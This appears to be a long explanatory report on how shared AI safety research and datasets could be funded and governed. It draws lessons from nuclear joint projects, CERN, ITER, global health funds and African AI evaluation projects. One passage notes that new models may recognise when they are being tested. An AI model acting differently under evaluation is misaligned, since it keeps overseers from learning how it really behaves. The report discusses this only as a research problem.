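Nuclear companies and regulators share safety research by splitting the cost of experiments. Their longest-running joint project began in 1958 at a research reactor in Halden, Norway, and now belongs to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Scientists fitted fuel rods with instruments and exposed them to conditions like those in a power station, including a sudden loss of cooling water. In such an accident, the fuel can break into fragments and spill out of its metal casing. Engineers used the measurements to check the computer programs that predict how fuel behaves.

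NEA's *Halden Reactor Project* reports around 80 supporting organisations in 17 countries, including regulators, power companies and fuel makers. Norway, as host, paid about 35% of the joint programme's cost, according to *The Halden Reactor Project*, a page by IFE, the Norwegian institute that ran the reactor.

NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* says the agency has completed close to 60 joint projects and typically keeps the results confidential to project members for three years after a project ends. After that, people who work for organisations in NEA member countries can ask for the data. Engineers elsewhere have no such right, so the results remain a club good even after the confidentiality period.

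IFE closed the Halden reactor in 2018 because of technical and financial problems, although many countries regarded it as a strategic asset. The NEA responded with a framework that spreads experiments over several reactors. Its *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* (FIDES-II) sets out the terms. The members planned to spend about €27 million from a common fund over two three-year periods. The French power company EDF pays €2.9 million of this and a Korean research institute pays €70,000, and both may use the results in their own research. New members need the approval of all existing members. The governing board looks for consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs the support of members who supply at least two-thirds of the money.

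In one experiment, scientists in Idaho subject heavily used nuclear fuel to a sudden burst of power and then examine the damage. American, French and Japanese public bodies are partners, and the reactor company Westinghouse provides access to the fuel. An AI company could similarly supply a model to a joint experiment.

Even rivals take part in this kind of research. In 2021 part of Halden's work became a separate project on how people and technology interact in nuclear plants. IFE's *OECD NEA Halden HTO Project* puts the project's budget for its first three years at 150 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $15 million). NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Halden HTO Project* (2024) lists two US government agencies as members and a Chinese state power company as an approved third party. But political conflict can end cooperation. Russia's membership of the Halden fuel project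 is suspended, and other countries have lost access to Russian test facilities.

Membership fees have not raised enough money. NEA (2024) reports that a few government bodies pay for most of the joint safety projects and doubt that they can afford more. It warned that important test facilities in Germany and Japan would also close. Fees stop outsiders from using the results for free, but a member can still hope that someone else will pay to keep the reactor open.

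Shared scrutiny may have protected the joint research at Halden from fraud. In 2019 IFE's managers received a warning about experiments there that individual customers had paid for. According to IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation*, staff secretly changed data or test set-ups in five projects for four customers between 1995 and 2003, but investigators found no misconduct in the joint project. IFE hired the investigators, but DSA, Norway's nuclear safety regulator, audited their work. Dozens of organisations that follow an experiment closely are harder to deceive than a single customer, though one case cannot prove that this made the difference.

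### Would a club suit AI safety?

A club has advantages for some AI safety research. It can charge for expensive experiments and handle material that is too dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about making pathogens. A company may be more willing to lend a model to 30 organisations under contract than to let anyone examine it. If regulators and developers have watched the same test, they have less reason to argue about what happened.

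But the confidentiality periods used in nuclear research are far too long for AI. FIDES-II results stay confidential until October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect, unless its board chooses another period. A fuel experiment can still be useful after that wait because a reactor may run for 60 years. AI changes much faster, and nine years ago the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only six months old.

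The wait also keeps findings from careless developers outside the club, whose accidents could harm members too. Software security has a better rule. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the manufacturer privately and publish after 90 days. An AI safety club could warn its members early and give them the dangerous details, then publish the general finding and the remedy within about three months.

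Members would still have a reason to pay, because they would choose the experiments. But under a rule like that of FIDES-II, companies that supplied more than a third of the money could together block any experiment likely to embarrass them. Regulators and independent scientists should therefore be able to order some tests without the companies' consent.

Full openness is still better for test methods, translated prompts and other material that costs little to share and gives attackers little help. Williams's results suggest that even mild restrictions on such material would discourage useful work.

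### CERN's cash and ITER's parts

Physicists need machines that are too expensive for most countries to build alone. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states, which pay for it in proportion to their national income:

contribution = budget × (country's income / all members' income)

CERN's members fund its budget of more than a billion Swiss francs a year in proportion to their national incomes, so a country with 15% of their combined income pays 15% of the budget. No country has to pay more than a quarter, and each has one vote in the governing council. Because members pay mainly in money, CERN's managers can decide what to buy and when.

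CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. In practice, the scientists who build an experiment analyse its data first. In 2020, the collaborations running the four main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider agreed to begin releasing research data about five years after collecting it.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The European Union covers about 45% of its construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States each cover about 9%. Members contribute mostly in kind, as finished parts, so each can spend the money at home and train its own industry. All of them share the resulting technology.

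In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to start the reactor in 2016. Under the schedule that ITER's managers proposed in 2024, research will start in 2034, and experiments with the fuel needed for large-scale fusion will follow in 2039. ITER's own cost estimates have passed €20 billion. The total is uncertain because each member pays its own manufacturers and absorbs their overruns. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put it at $65 billion, a figure ITER disputed.

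Contributions in kind make delays more likely because the parts have to fit together. Suppose each of the seven members has an independent 90% chance of delivering on time. The chance that all of them do is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Cash contributions to CERN work like a summation good, because a late payment from one member leaves the laboratory with only a little less money for a while. ITER depends on members delivering parts, and assembly may stop if a vital one is late. The slowest supplier can therefore set the pace, as with a weakest-link good. Dividing the work can also mean that several factories learn to make the same thing. European and Korean manufacturers both built sections of ITER's steel reactor chamber, and some sections had misshapen edges that took years to repair.

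ITER would have been difficult however its members paid for it, because nobody had built a fusion reactor on that scale. A 2013 management review also criticised its weak leadership. Contributions in kind can succeed. Universities and institutes in many countries supplied much of the equipment for the Large Hadron Collider's giant detectors.

Neither project had to compete with companies that owned better equipment. Particle physics has little immediate commercial value, so a physicist who wanted to use the most powerful collider had to go to CERN. The best AI models, by contrast, belong to competing companies. A collider also stays useful for decades, whereas AI chips that arrived as late as ITER's parts would already be obsolete.

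### A CERN for AI safety?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have large amounts of computing power, skilled engineers and agreements with leading developers for access to their models. Top researchers would work there to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. The Project would publish its safety findings, while members could jointly own inventions with commercial value or license them cheaply. This would give countries a reason to join without restricting the safety findings to members.

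Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, openly acknowledge that such companies might refuse to cooperate because visiting researchers could copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or learn how to build a similar one. They suggest limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and giving each researcher only the access that the work requires. A researcher testing a model for dangerous behaviour may only need to send it questions, while one studying its internal workings needs the weights but may be able to use an older model.

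Later experience supports part of this plan. The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models by agreement with the developers, and anyone can study the internal workings of open-weight models. But the United States and Britain are close allies. Companies would be far more reluctant to give the same access to a laboratory with Chinese members, and Ho and colleagues eventually want broad membership so that developers around the world will trust and use the findings. Older models are also a poor substitute for new ones when a problem appears only in the new ones, as may happen with a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

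The Project could also weaken safety work inside companies by hiring away the people who do it. If 100 researchers moved there and each got 20% less done because they were further from the newest models, the loss would equal the work of 20 researchers. To offset this, the Project would have to attract 25 people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, assuming they were as productive as the other researchers there. Ho and colleagues suggest that company researchers could hold posts in both places. This would keep them close to the models, but they might then have to judge a product they stood to profit from.

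Ho and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about whether the Project would be the best way to make AI safer. Later proposals would have the laboratory build its own models, to avoid the access problem. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its researchers would not need a company's permission, but every leading company and country would have to give up its own work on such AI. That is a much greater sacrifice than CERN required of its members, who gave up no profitable industry.

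In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a European-led "CERN for AI" that would develop its own trustworthy models. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, several times what CERN spends. The European Commission also compared its plan for huge computing centres to CERN that year. The centres could help safety researchers, but computing power is rival, and companies would want it for their own products. "CERN for AI" can therefore mean a safety laboratory, a competitor to OpenAI or a set of data centres.

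FIDES-II may be a better template than CERN for joint safety research. Under a similar arrangement, members would pay cash into a common fund and run each experiment where the necessary AI model already was, at a company or a government institute. This would avoid the cost of a new laboratory and the need to move secret weights across borders. Developers would still contribute in kind by providing their models, and any one of them could hold up an experiment by refusing. Before work began, the contract would have to set a date for access, or a regulator would have to require access.

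| Case | What participants share | Who pays | Who gets access | Result | Poorest fit with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | DNA sequences | Mainly NIH and the Wellcome Trust | Everyone, within about a day | Reference genome, completed in 2003 | Immediate release could help attackers |
| Protein Data Bank | Protein structures | Public agencies and charities in several regions | Everyone, free | Wide use in drug research, and AlphaFold | AI companies do not need journals |
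| NEA joint projects | Reactor experiments and data | Regulators, research bodies and companies | Members first, then NEA countries on request | Shared evidence on reactor safety | Findings about AI would be out of date before release |
| CERN | Accelerators and discoveries | Member states, by national income | Open results, with data released later | Higgs boson | Companies own the best AI models |
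| ITER | Reactor parts and technology | Seven members, mostly in kind | Members share the technology | Reactor still under construction | AI changes too fast for such long delays |

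## Who pays for shared data and safety research?

Two funders paid for 90% of the human sequencing in the Human Genome Project, so they could set its rules. AI safety research has no such dominant funders. Companies do much of it themselves, and a few governments and foundations pay for most of the rest. Most of the money for shared datasets comes from the ordinary budgets of weather services, hospitals and research agencies. Only a few small funds pay to collect data specifically for AI.

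### The sums on record

Among AI safety institutes with published budgets, Britain's has by far the most money. The country's science ministry, DSIT (2025), plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to continue its current work. If inflation is 2%, the £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £57 million buys in 2026/27. The ministry plans to give the Met Office, Britain's weather service, more than five times as much as the institute in 2026/27.

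The other institutes' figures are older and harder to compare. The US figure is a ceiling Congress set for one year, while the Canadian figure is a sum the government promised over five years. Singapore's government turned an existing research centre into its institute, and its figure covers the whole centre, including work on privacy technology.

Several funds pay outside researchers. Britain's Alignment Project supports work on making AI systems act as people intend, with money from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. They and several philanthropists paid for its AI Safety Fund. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder in the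 field. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The largest new fund for datasets is Current AI, which France, several foundations and some companies launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It supports open data and tools, and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Google's charity, a Canadian development agency and the Rockefeller Foundation started the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in poorer countries. The BBC reported in 2025 that a Gates Foundation grant had paid for 9,000 hours of recorded speech in African languages, which works out at about $240 an hour.

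| Recipient or fund | Sum | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | DSIT |
| US institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024 | US Congress |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Canadian government |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million | From 2022 | Singapore's government |
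| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Total by February 2026 | UK government |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Announced in October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
| Technical safety grants | About $40 million | One call for proposals, 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| Current AI | $400 million | Pledged in February 2025 | Current AI |
| Lacuna Fund | $4 million | At its launch in 2020 | Lacuna Fund |
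| African speech recordings | $2.2 million | Reported in 2025 | BBC |
| Corporate investment in AI | $252.3 billion | 2024 | Stanford University's AI Index |

The safety sums in the table, spread over the years they cover, total between $150 million and $200 million a year, less than 0.1% of corporate AI investment in 2024. The AI Index's investment figure includes mergers and takeovers, so not all of it goes into building AI, but the scale of investment has not shrunk since 2024. Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres in July 2026 on the "hundreds of billions of dollars" going into AI while many developing countries receive very little.

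### Why nobody knows the total

The biggest unknown is how much AI companies spend on safety, because they do not publish it in a comparable form. If the leading developers together employ 300 safety researchers at $500,000 each, including computers, they spend $150 million a year, which would roughly double the visible total. If they employ 2,000 at $1 million each, they spend $2 billion a year, many times the amount in the table.

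Even if all the accounts were public, accountants would disagree about what counts as safety spending. A company that spends $100 million on reinforcement learning from human feedback could count all of it or none of it. Governments have the same difficulty with an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities and also advises ministries on buying software.

The same money can also be counted more than once. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project could appear as company spending, in the project's total, and in the accounts of a university that receives a grant. It is also unclear how much of the $25 billion the OpenAI Foundation promised in October 2025 will go toward protecting society from AI's risks, because the promise also covers curing diseases and OpenAI did not say how it would divide the money.

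Counting papers avoids some of these problems. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found about 30,000 AI safety papers from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. But the share of papers may differ from the share of spending, because a paper can cost $5,000 or $5 million and companies choose what to publish. Safety research certainly receives less than 2% of corporate investment, which would be $5 billion a year, because most of that investment goes to chips, buildings and acquisitions.

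Total spending on safety research is therefore probably between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars a year, a small share of what companies invest in AI even at the high end. The uncertainty matters more when a government is deciding what to fund, because it cannot tell which problems the companies are already working on.

### Money for launches and money for upkeep

A minister can announce a new dataset at a summit, but correcting its errors years later attracts little publicity. Research agencies also tend to reward new findings, so a curator who fixes old entries has little to show them.

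Open datasets are especially vulnerable to underfunding because anyone can take the data for free, which leaves their makers with nothing to sell. *Enabling an Open-Source AI Ecosystem as a Building Block for Public AI* (Odrozek, Mishra et al., 2025) draws on the experience of 30 builders of open datasets and describes maintenance that depends on volunteers and short grants. Yet maintenance can cost more than construction. If a dataset costs $1 million to build and $150,000 a year to maintain, total maintenance spending passes the construction cost in the seventh year.

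The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) lost its funding in this way. It collects what scientists know about the genes of thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists use as a standard laboratory species. The US National Science Foundation had paid for TAIR since 1999 but decided in 2009 to phase out its support over the next few years. The database's staff moved it to a non-profit organisation and, from 2013, charged companies and universities for subscriptions. This kept TAIR running but made its newest data a club good, since new entries become free to everyone only after a year. Williams's findings on Celera's genes suggest that such a delay slows research somewhat, though losing the database would have slowed it more.

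Relying on a single funder can also put a whole database at risk. The CVE catalogue gives every publicly known software flaw its own number, and security teams around the world rely on it. In April 2025, the US government contract that paid for it nearly expired before the government extended it for 11 months. A shared catalogue of AI incidents would need several funders from the start.

Odrozek and colleagues suggest that companies that benefit from open datasets should help maintain them. One of their models is Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells Wikipedia's contents to companies in a fast, well-organised form while the encyclopedia stays free. It brought in $3.2 million in the 2022–23 financial year, less than 2% of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue. That would be enough to maintain a modest dataset, but few datasets are nearly as valuable to search engines as Wikipedia.

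Safety tests need upkeep too. Their questions leak into training data, and researchers have to recheck AI judges whenever they replace the underlying model. The British institute's four-year budget is unusual because it pays for this kind of continuing work.

### Seven ways to pay

| Method | Why anyone pays | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Membership dues | Members choose the work and may see results first | Outsiders may lose access, and members can leave |
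| Voluntary pledges | Goodwill and reputation | Donors promise too little or pay late |
| Matching | Each payment brings in other people's money | The others might have paid anyway |
| Contributions in kind | Donors can give what they already have or make at home | The gift may not be what the project needs |
| Levies on users | A law or contract requires it | Governments must agree to impose them |
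| Prizes | The funder pays only for success | Entrants have to find money first |
| Purchase commitments | The funder pays only for delivery | The buyer must describe the product in advance |

CERN's dues give its managers cash they can count on, whereas ITER has to wait for its members to deliver parts. In AI, the usual in-kind contribution is computing time, which Amazon's cloud business has given to the Alignment Project. Computing time with a list price of $1 million costs a cloud company with idle chips much less than that to provide, so the company can give generously. But a laboratory that is short of researchers can't use computing time to pay salaries.

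Voluntary pledges can raise very large sums. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria asks donors for money every few years and sought $18 billion in its latest round. Donors promised $11.34 billion at a meeting in Johannesburg, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*. The final total, reported in the Global Fund's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of US$12.64 Billion* (2026), was $12.64 billion, which is 30% below the target.

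Donors then have to pay what they pledged. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) reports that by 31 March 2026 donors had paid 86% of the previous round's pledges, as later adjusted, and 8% of the new round's. The low figure for the new round is expected, because that round pays for work over several years. But a manager cannot rely on the unpaid 92% to sign a long contract with a scientist.

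Prizes and purchase commitments shift the risk of failure from the funder to the people doing the work. The US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and in August 2025 it gave the winning team $4 million. It also had the finalists publish their systems, so the prize produced a public good. But a team with a 10% chance of winning $4 million can expect $400,000 on average, so it needs another reason to take part if its entry costs $1 million. DARPA therefore gave some small companies money in advance.

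The best-known purchase commitment dates from 2009, when five countries and the Gates Foundation set aside $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumonia vaccines for poor countries. The first vaccines were already close to completion, so the money mainly encouraged manufacturers to build enough capacity. A similar promise could work for a dataset, because a buyer can specify 1,000 hours of Yoruba speech and have native speakers check a sample. Nobody can yet write an equally clear specification for a method that detects whether an AI system is deceiving its users.

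Governments could also pay for data that already exist. Aaronson (2023), in *Could a Global "Wicked Problems Agency" Incentivize Data Sharing?*, proposes an international agency that would rent useful data from companies and governments, protect it, and analyse it for problems such as climate change. Aaronson argues that many firms do not know what data they hold, and that rent would give them a reason to find out. Voluntary "data for good" programmes last only as long as a company's managers want them to. Setting the price would be the hard part, because a company knows the faults in its data better than the agency does.

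### How matching changes the decision

A country that gains 0.4 units from each unit spent on safety research will not fund it alone, because the research would be worth less to it than it spent. If other donors add two units for every unit the country gives, each unit it gives results in three units of research spending. These are worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units to the country, which is more than it gave, so it will contribute.

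| Units others add per unit given | Units bought | Worth to the country | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

For a country that gains *b* per unit and attracts *m* units of matching money, giving pays when:

b × (1 + m) > 1

Donors can match contributions out of self-interest. If three countries each gain 0.4 from every unit that any of them contributes, they could agree to match one another, so that each pays 1 and gets 1.2. A fourth country that stays out would still get 1.2 without paying, so the agreement prevents free-riding only among its members.

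The offer also has to be truly conditional. If the others will spend their two units whatever happens, the country gets 0.8 without paying, and its own unit adds only 0.4. Donors who care about a problem find it hard to make a convincing threat to do nothing.

The United States attached such a condition to its $4.6 billion pledge to the health fund. Other donors must give at least $2 for each American dollar, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States*. If the American pledge has not changed since, the final total includes about $8 billion from other donors, enough to match only $4 billion. On a strict reading of the condition, they would have to give almost $1.2 billion more to release the last $600 million or so. The condition gives them a strong reason to do so, but if they give less, the fund loses American money as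 well as theirs.

Evidence from individual donors suggests that offering to match gifts matters more than the size of the match. In an experiment published in 2007, Karlan and List sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past supporters of an American charity. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19%, but adding two or three dollars per dollar given worked no better than adding one. Finance ministries may weigh the size of a match more carefully than households do, but someone designing a safety fund should still try a small match before paying for a large one.

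### The Cali Fund's first $1,000

Companies use genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops, and they can download most of those sequences for free. In 2024, the members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed that large companies that benefit from this data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue towards protecting nature. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 to collect the money, at least half of which should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

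The payments are voluntary. At the suggested rate, a drug company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million. By the end of 2025, the Cali Fund had received $1,000, all from the company TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). The fund had made no grants.

Ten months is a short trial, and some companies may be waiting to see what national laws will require. But a company that pays gets only the sequences that its rivals can download for free. The WHO's flu framework does raise money from companies, because it ties payment to the use of the WHO's laboratory network, which supplies physical virus samples that can't be downloaded.

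Governments can also raise money through compulsory charges. Unitaid, which buys medicines for poor countries, has received more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. France and several other countries require airlines to collect it, so no airline loses customers to a competitor that refuses.

### A global fund for AI, still on paper

In September 2024, the UN's expert advisory body proposed a global fund for AI, but governments did not create it. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that month, they asked the Secretary-General only to develop voluntary "financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*).

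The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) set out those options the following July. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would get a group of countries with almost no AI capacity running their first projects within two to four years. Most of the money would come from governments and foundations. Large technology platforms might also voluntarily contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions.

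To raise $3 billion a year at 0.05%, the platforms would have to handle $6 trillion of such transactions, roughly the value of the world's online retail sales. At 0.01%, they would have to handle $30 trillion. The UN cites Unitaid's ticket charge as an inspiration, but a voluntary contribution is more like the Cali Fund.

Another option is to borrow. Donor governments have made legally binding promises to pay the vaccine alliance Gavi over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those promises so that Gavi can spend the money at once. SOFF hopes to do something similar for weather stations. Such bonds make money available sooner but don't increase the total, which makes sense when children need vaccinating now. The UN suggests using them for data centres. AI chips become outdated within several years, so donors might still be paying for machines that the recipients had already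 scrapped, whereas a collection of speech recordings or climate records would outlast the debt.

The UN also lists a planned $60 billion fund for Africa among recent announcements, and warns that several of them had no clear source of money. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing. The UN's own fund would be temporary, with a plan to close once it had met its goals. Recipients would then need another way to pay for electricity, repairs and staff.

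Guterres told the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 that the fund's target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). In July, Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported a promise of recommendations "soon". The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when Guterres spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

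Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Barbados summit called for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, and that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Chips being used by one project are unavailable to others, so a pool mainly helps the region that has it. There is a stronger case for global funding of testing. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel on AI sees value in countries testing systems in their own languages because this shows where the systems fail or are unsafe. For example, a published finding that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa would be useful to Hausa speakers everywhere and to the model's developer.

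### Should developers pay for their own safety work?

AI developers, not taxpayers, should pay to test their own products before release, because they create the risk, earn the revenue and have the models. Such tests are a cost of making the product, like crash tests for a car, and public money might replace what the company would have spent.

Companies have less reason to fund research that mainly helps other people. A company that discovers a way to make open-weight models safer may earn nothing from it if it sells only closed ones. It also has little reason to pay for translating thousands of test prompts into Telugu if few of its customers speak the language. Public-goods theory predicts that such work will be undersupplied, however wealthy the companies are.

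Voluntary promises are also hard to enforce. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received it, citing unnamed sources.

Company funding may also make results harder for outsiders to trust. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues reviewed research on drug and medical device studies and found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference. For example, a sponsor can run a careful trial that compares its product with a weak competitor. An AI company could similarly choose tests on which its model does well.

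Public money doesn't guarantee independence, though. The British institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and a developer embarrassed by a report could refuse to let it test the next model. A government that wants AI companies to open offices in its capital also has a motive to soften its criticism of them.

Researchers' independence depends more on who chooses them and whether they may publish without permission than on who funds them. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, but the British institute runs the project. This protects researchers better than a direct grant from OpenAI would, but the project could still lose future funding if a company dislikes the findings and declines to give again. The UK government avoided that problem on a smaller scale in March 2025 by opening its own £5 million programme for research on AI misuse and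 the protection of critical systems.

A compulsory fee would make the industry pay without giving companies a veto over how the money is spent. American nuclear power companies pay most of the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides for itself what to inspect. A fee of 0.1% on AI developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than Britain spends on its institute. The law would have to fix the rate for several years, because otherwise the companies would lobby to cut it after unwelcome reports.

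The case for making AI companies pay is weaker for datasets. Governments would need flood records and cancer registries even without AI, and most of the benefit goes to the public. It is fair to charge companies for faster delivery or special formats, as ECMWF does. But if there were a charge for the records themselves, a start-up in Dhaka that wants to improve flood warnings would have to pay it too.

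## Who controls the shared goods, and who gains from them?

Anyone can download ECMWF's forecasts or the test data from the multilingual exercise, but using them takes computers and trained staff, and a safety test also needs a model to test. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel on AI's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. All other countries share the remaining 10%.

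Testing also costs more in many African and Asian languages than in English, because AI companies charge by the token and models split text in those languages into more tokens than the same text in English. If a language needs three times as many tokens, a test that costs $100 in English costs $300, and an institute in Nairobi has to obtain US dollars to pay for it.

Opening a dataset can widen the gap between its users. Suppose a free archive of flood records is worth $10 million to an insurer with fifty data scientists and $100,000 to a ministry with one. Both gain, but the insurer gains far more. Closing the archive would narrow the gap but leave both worse off. Paying for a second data scientist at the ministry would also narrow it, and both would keep the benefits of the archive.

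### Twelve African projects

A ministry with plenty of free computing time may still have no say over what it tests or publishes. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, therefore separate taking part in an AI evaluation from controlling it. They ask about four things:

- Power: who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority), and who controls the computers, data, money and models (infrastructure authority)?
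- Access: on what terms can evaluators use these resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place it is meant to inform?
- Independence: can the evaluators choose a target, run the test, publish the results and repeat it without anyone else's approval?

From more than 200 sources covering November 2022 to December 2025, they found twelve African projects with enough documentation to judge.

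| Pattern | Project | What it examined | Design / infrastructure | African evaluators' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Joint multilingual exercise | Safeguards in ten languages | Outside / outside | None |
| | Kenya's part in the joint agent exercise | Fraud and leaks of information | Shared / outside | Minimal |
| | Georgia Tech and Google | Cultural bias in medical AI | Outside / outside | Not assessed |
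| | University of Barcelona | AI for scans of unborn babies | Outside / outside | Not assessed |
| Dependent innovation | Uhura | Science and truthfulness in six languages | African / outside | Partial |
| | AfroBench | 15 tasks across 64 languages | African / outside | Partial |
| | IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | African / outside | Partial |
| | Qhala | Flaws in OpenAI's HealthBench | African / none used | Of the critique only |
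| | Rwandan-led review | AI in African universities | African / none used | Of the analysis only |
| Constrained independence | Lelapa AI | A small model for African languages | African / partly African | Partial |
| | Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in two languages | African / African | High |
| | SAfriSenti | Opinions in 115,000 tweets | African / African | High |

In the middle group, a team can design its own test and still depend on others. Uhura, by African researchers, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Either company could have ended that access, and the researchers saw only the models' answers, not their internal workings. IrokoBench drew on support from five short-term sources.

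No team that controlled only the design achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource but a company's credits as only partly so. One reason to treat them differently is that a company may be paying for tests of its own product. But a foundation can decline to renew a grant, and Sunbird relied on one. If the coders had treated grants like credits, SAfriSenti might have been the only project with high independence, because its team used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

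More computing power would not have changed some of these cases. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost around $60 to rent at $3 an hour. The Barcelona study ran on one ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied its scans, and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain.

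Calling such a case "extractive" describes who was in charge, not who gained. After the Barcelona team adjusted its model using a few local patients, the model scored above 0.98 on the African scans, where 1 is perfect. A hospital in Malawi could benefit a great deal from that model without having designed it, if it can obtain the model and has someone to run it.

### Kenya writes the tasks and Singapore runs them

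Scarcity in Africa might explain these patterns, so Adan and colleagues also studied the international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members are mostly rich. They coded each member's role in the network's three joint testing exercises. The United States did not take part in the third, which leaves 29 roles.

| Role | Number of the 29 | Ran models? |
|---|---|---|
| Led an exercise or one of its parts | 8 | Yes |
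| Ran models without leading | 5 | Yes |
| Wrote tasks, translated, judged answers or helped with analysis | 9 | None recorded |
| Undocumented | 7 | Unknown |

Every institute that led also ran the models. The seven undocumented roles all come from the first exercise, whose report names only its three leaders. The fourth pattern of control, running tests without designing them, appears only in these exercises, where the EU's AI Office ran cyber tests that others had designed.

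Kenya is the network's only African member. In the multilingual exercise, its staff judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. They did more in the agent exercise, building ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools an agent would need. Among the other institutes that did not lead that exercise, only France's contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, with its own scoring guides. Of the four institutes that helped design the exercise without leading it, Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model.

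Control over scoring matters because scoring was weakest in the languages the leaders knew least. In the agent exercise, the AI judges' assessments differed from human ones most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member to check the Telugu and Hindi scoring. Kenya's staff could see the mistakes in Kiswahili but had no documented right to change the judge and rerun the test.

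Income alone does not explain who runs the models, since Canada has no recorded runs either. It also isn't clear that anyone kept Kenya or Canada from running them, because the institutes may have agreed to specialise. Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so some roles may have gone unrecorded. The twelve African projects are not a representative sample, and two of them are Kenya's parts in the joint exercises, so the two sets of evidence overlap. Few university teams anywhere would meet the study's standard for independent testing. A comparison with European teams that rely on cloud credits would show how much of the problem is specific to Africa.

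Even so, the remedies it proposes are sensible, and some are cheap. Each participant would lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and would get models and computing power directly instead of through the leader. Written terms would last several years and let participants publish separately and reuse the tools they helped build. Direct access would be cheap for Gemma 2, one of the two models in the multilingual exercise, because anyone may download it and its 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end chip. For closed models, the developer would also have to agree to provide access.

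### Three ways to keep a say over speech

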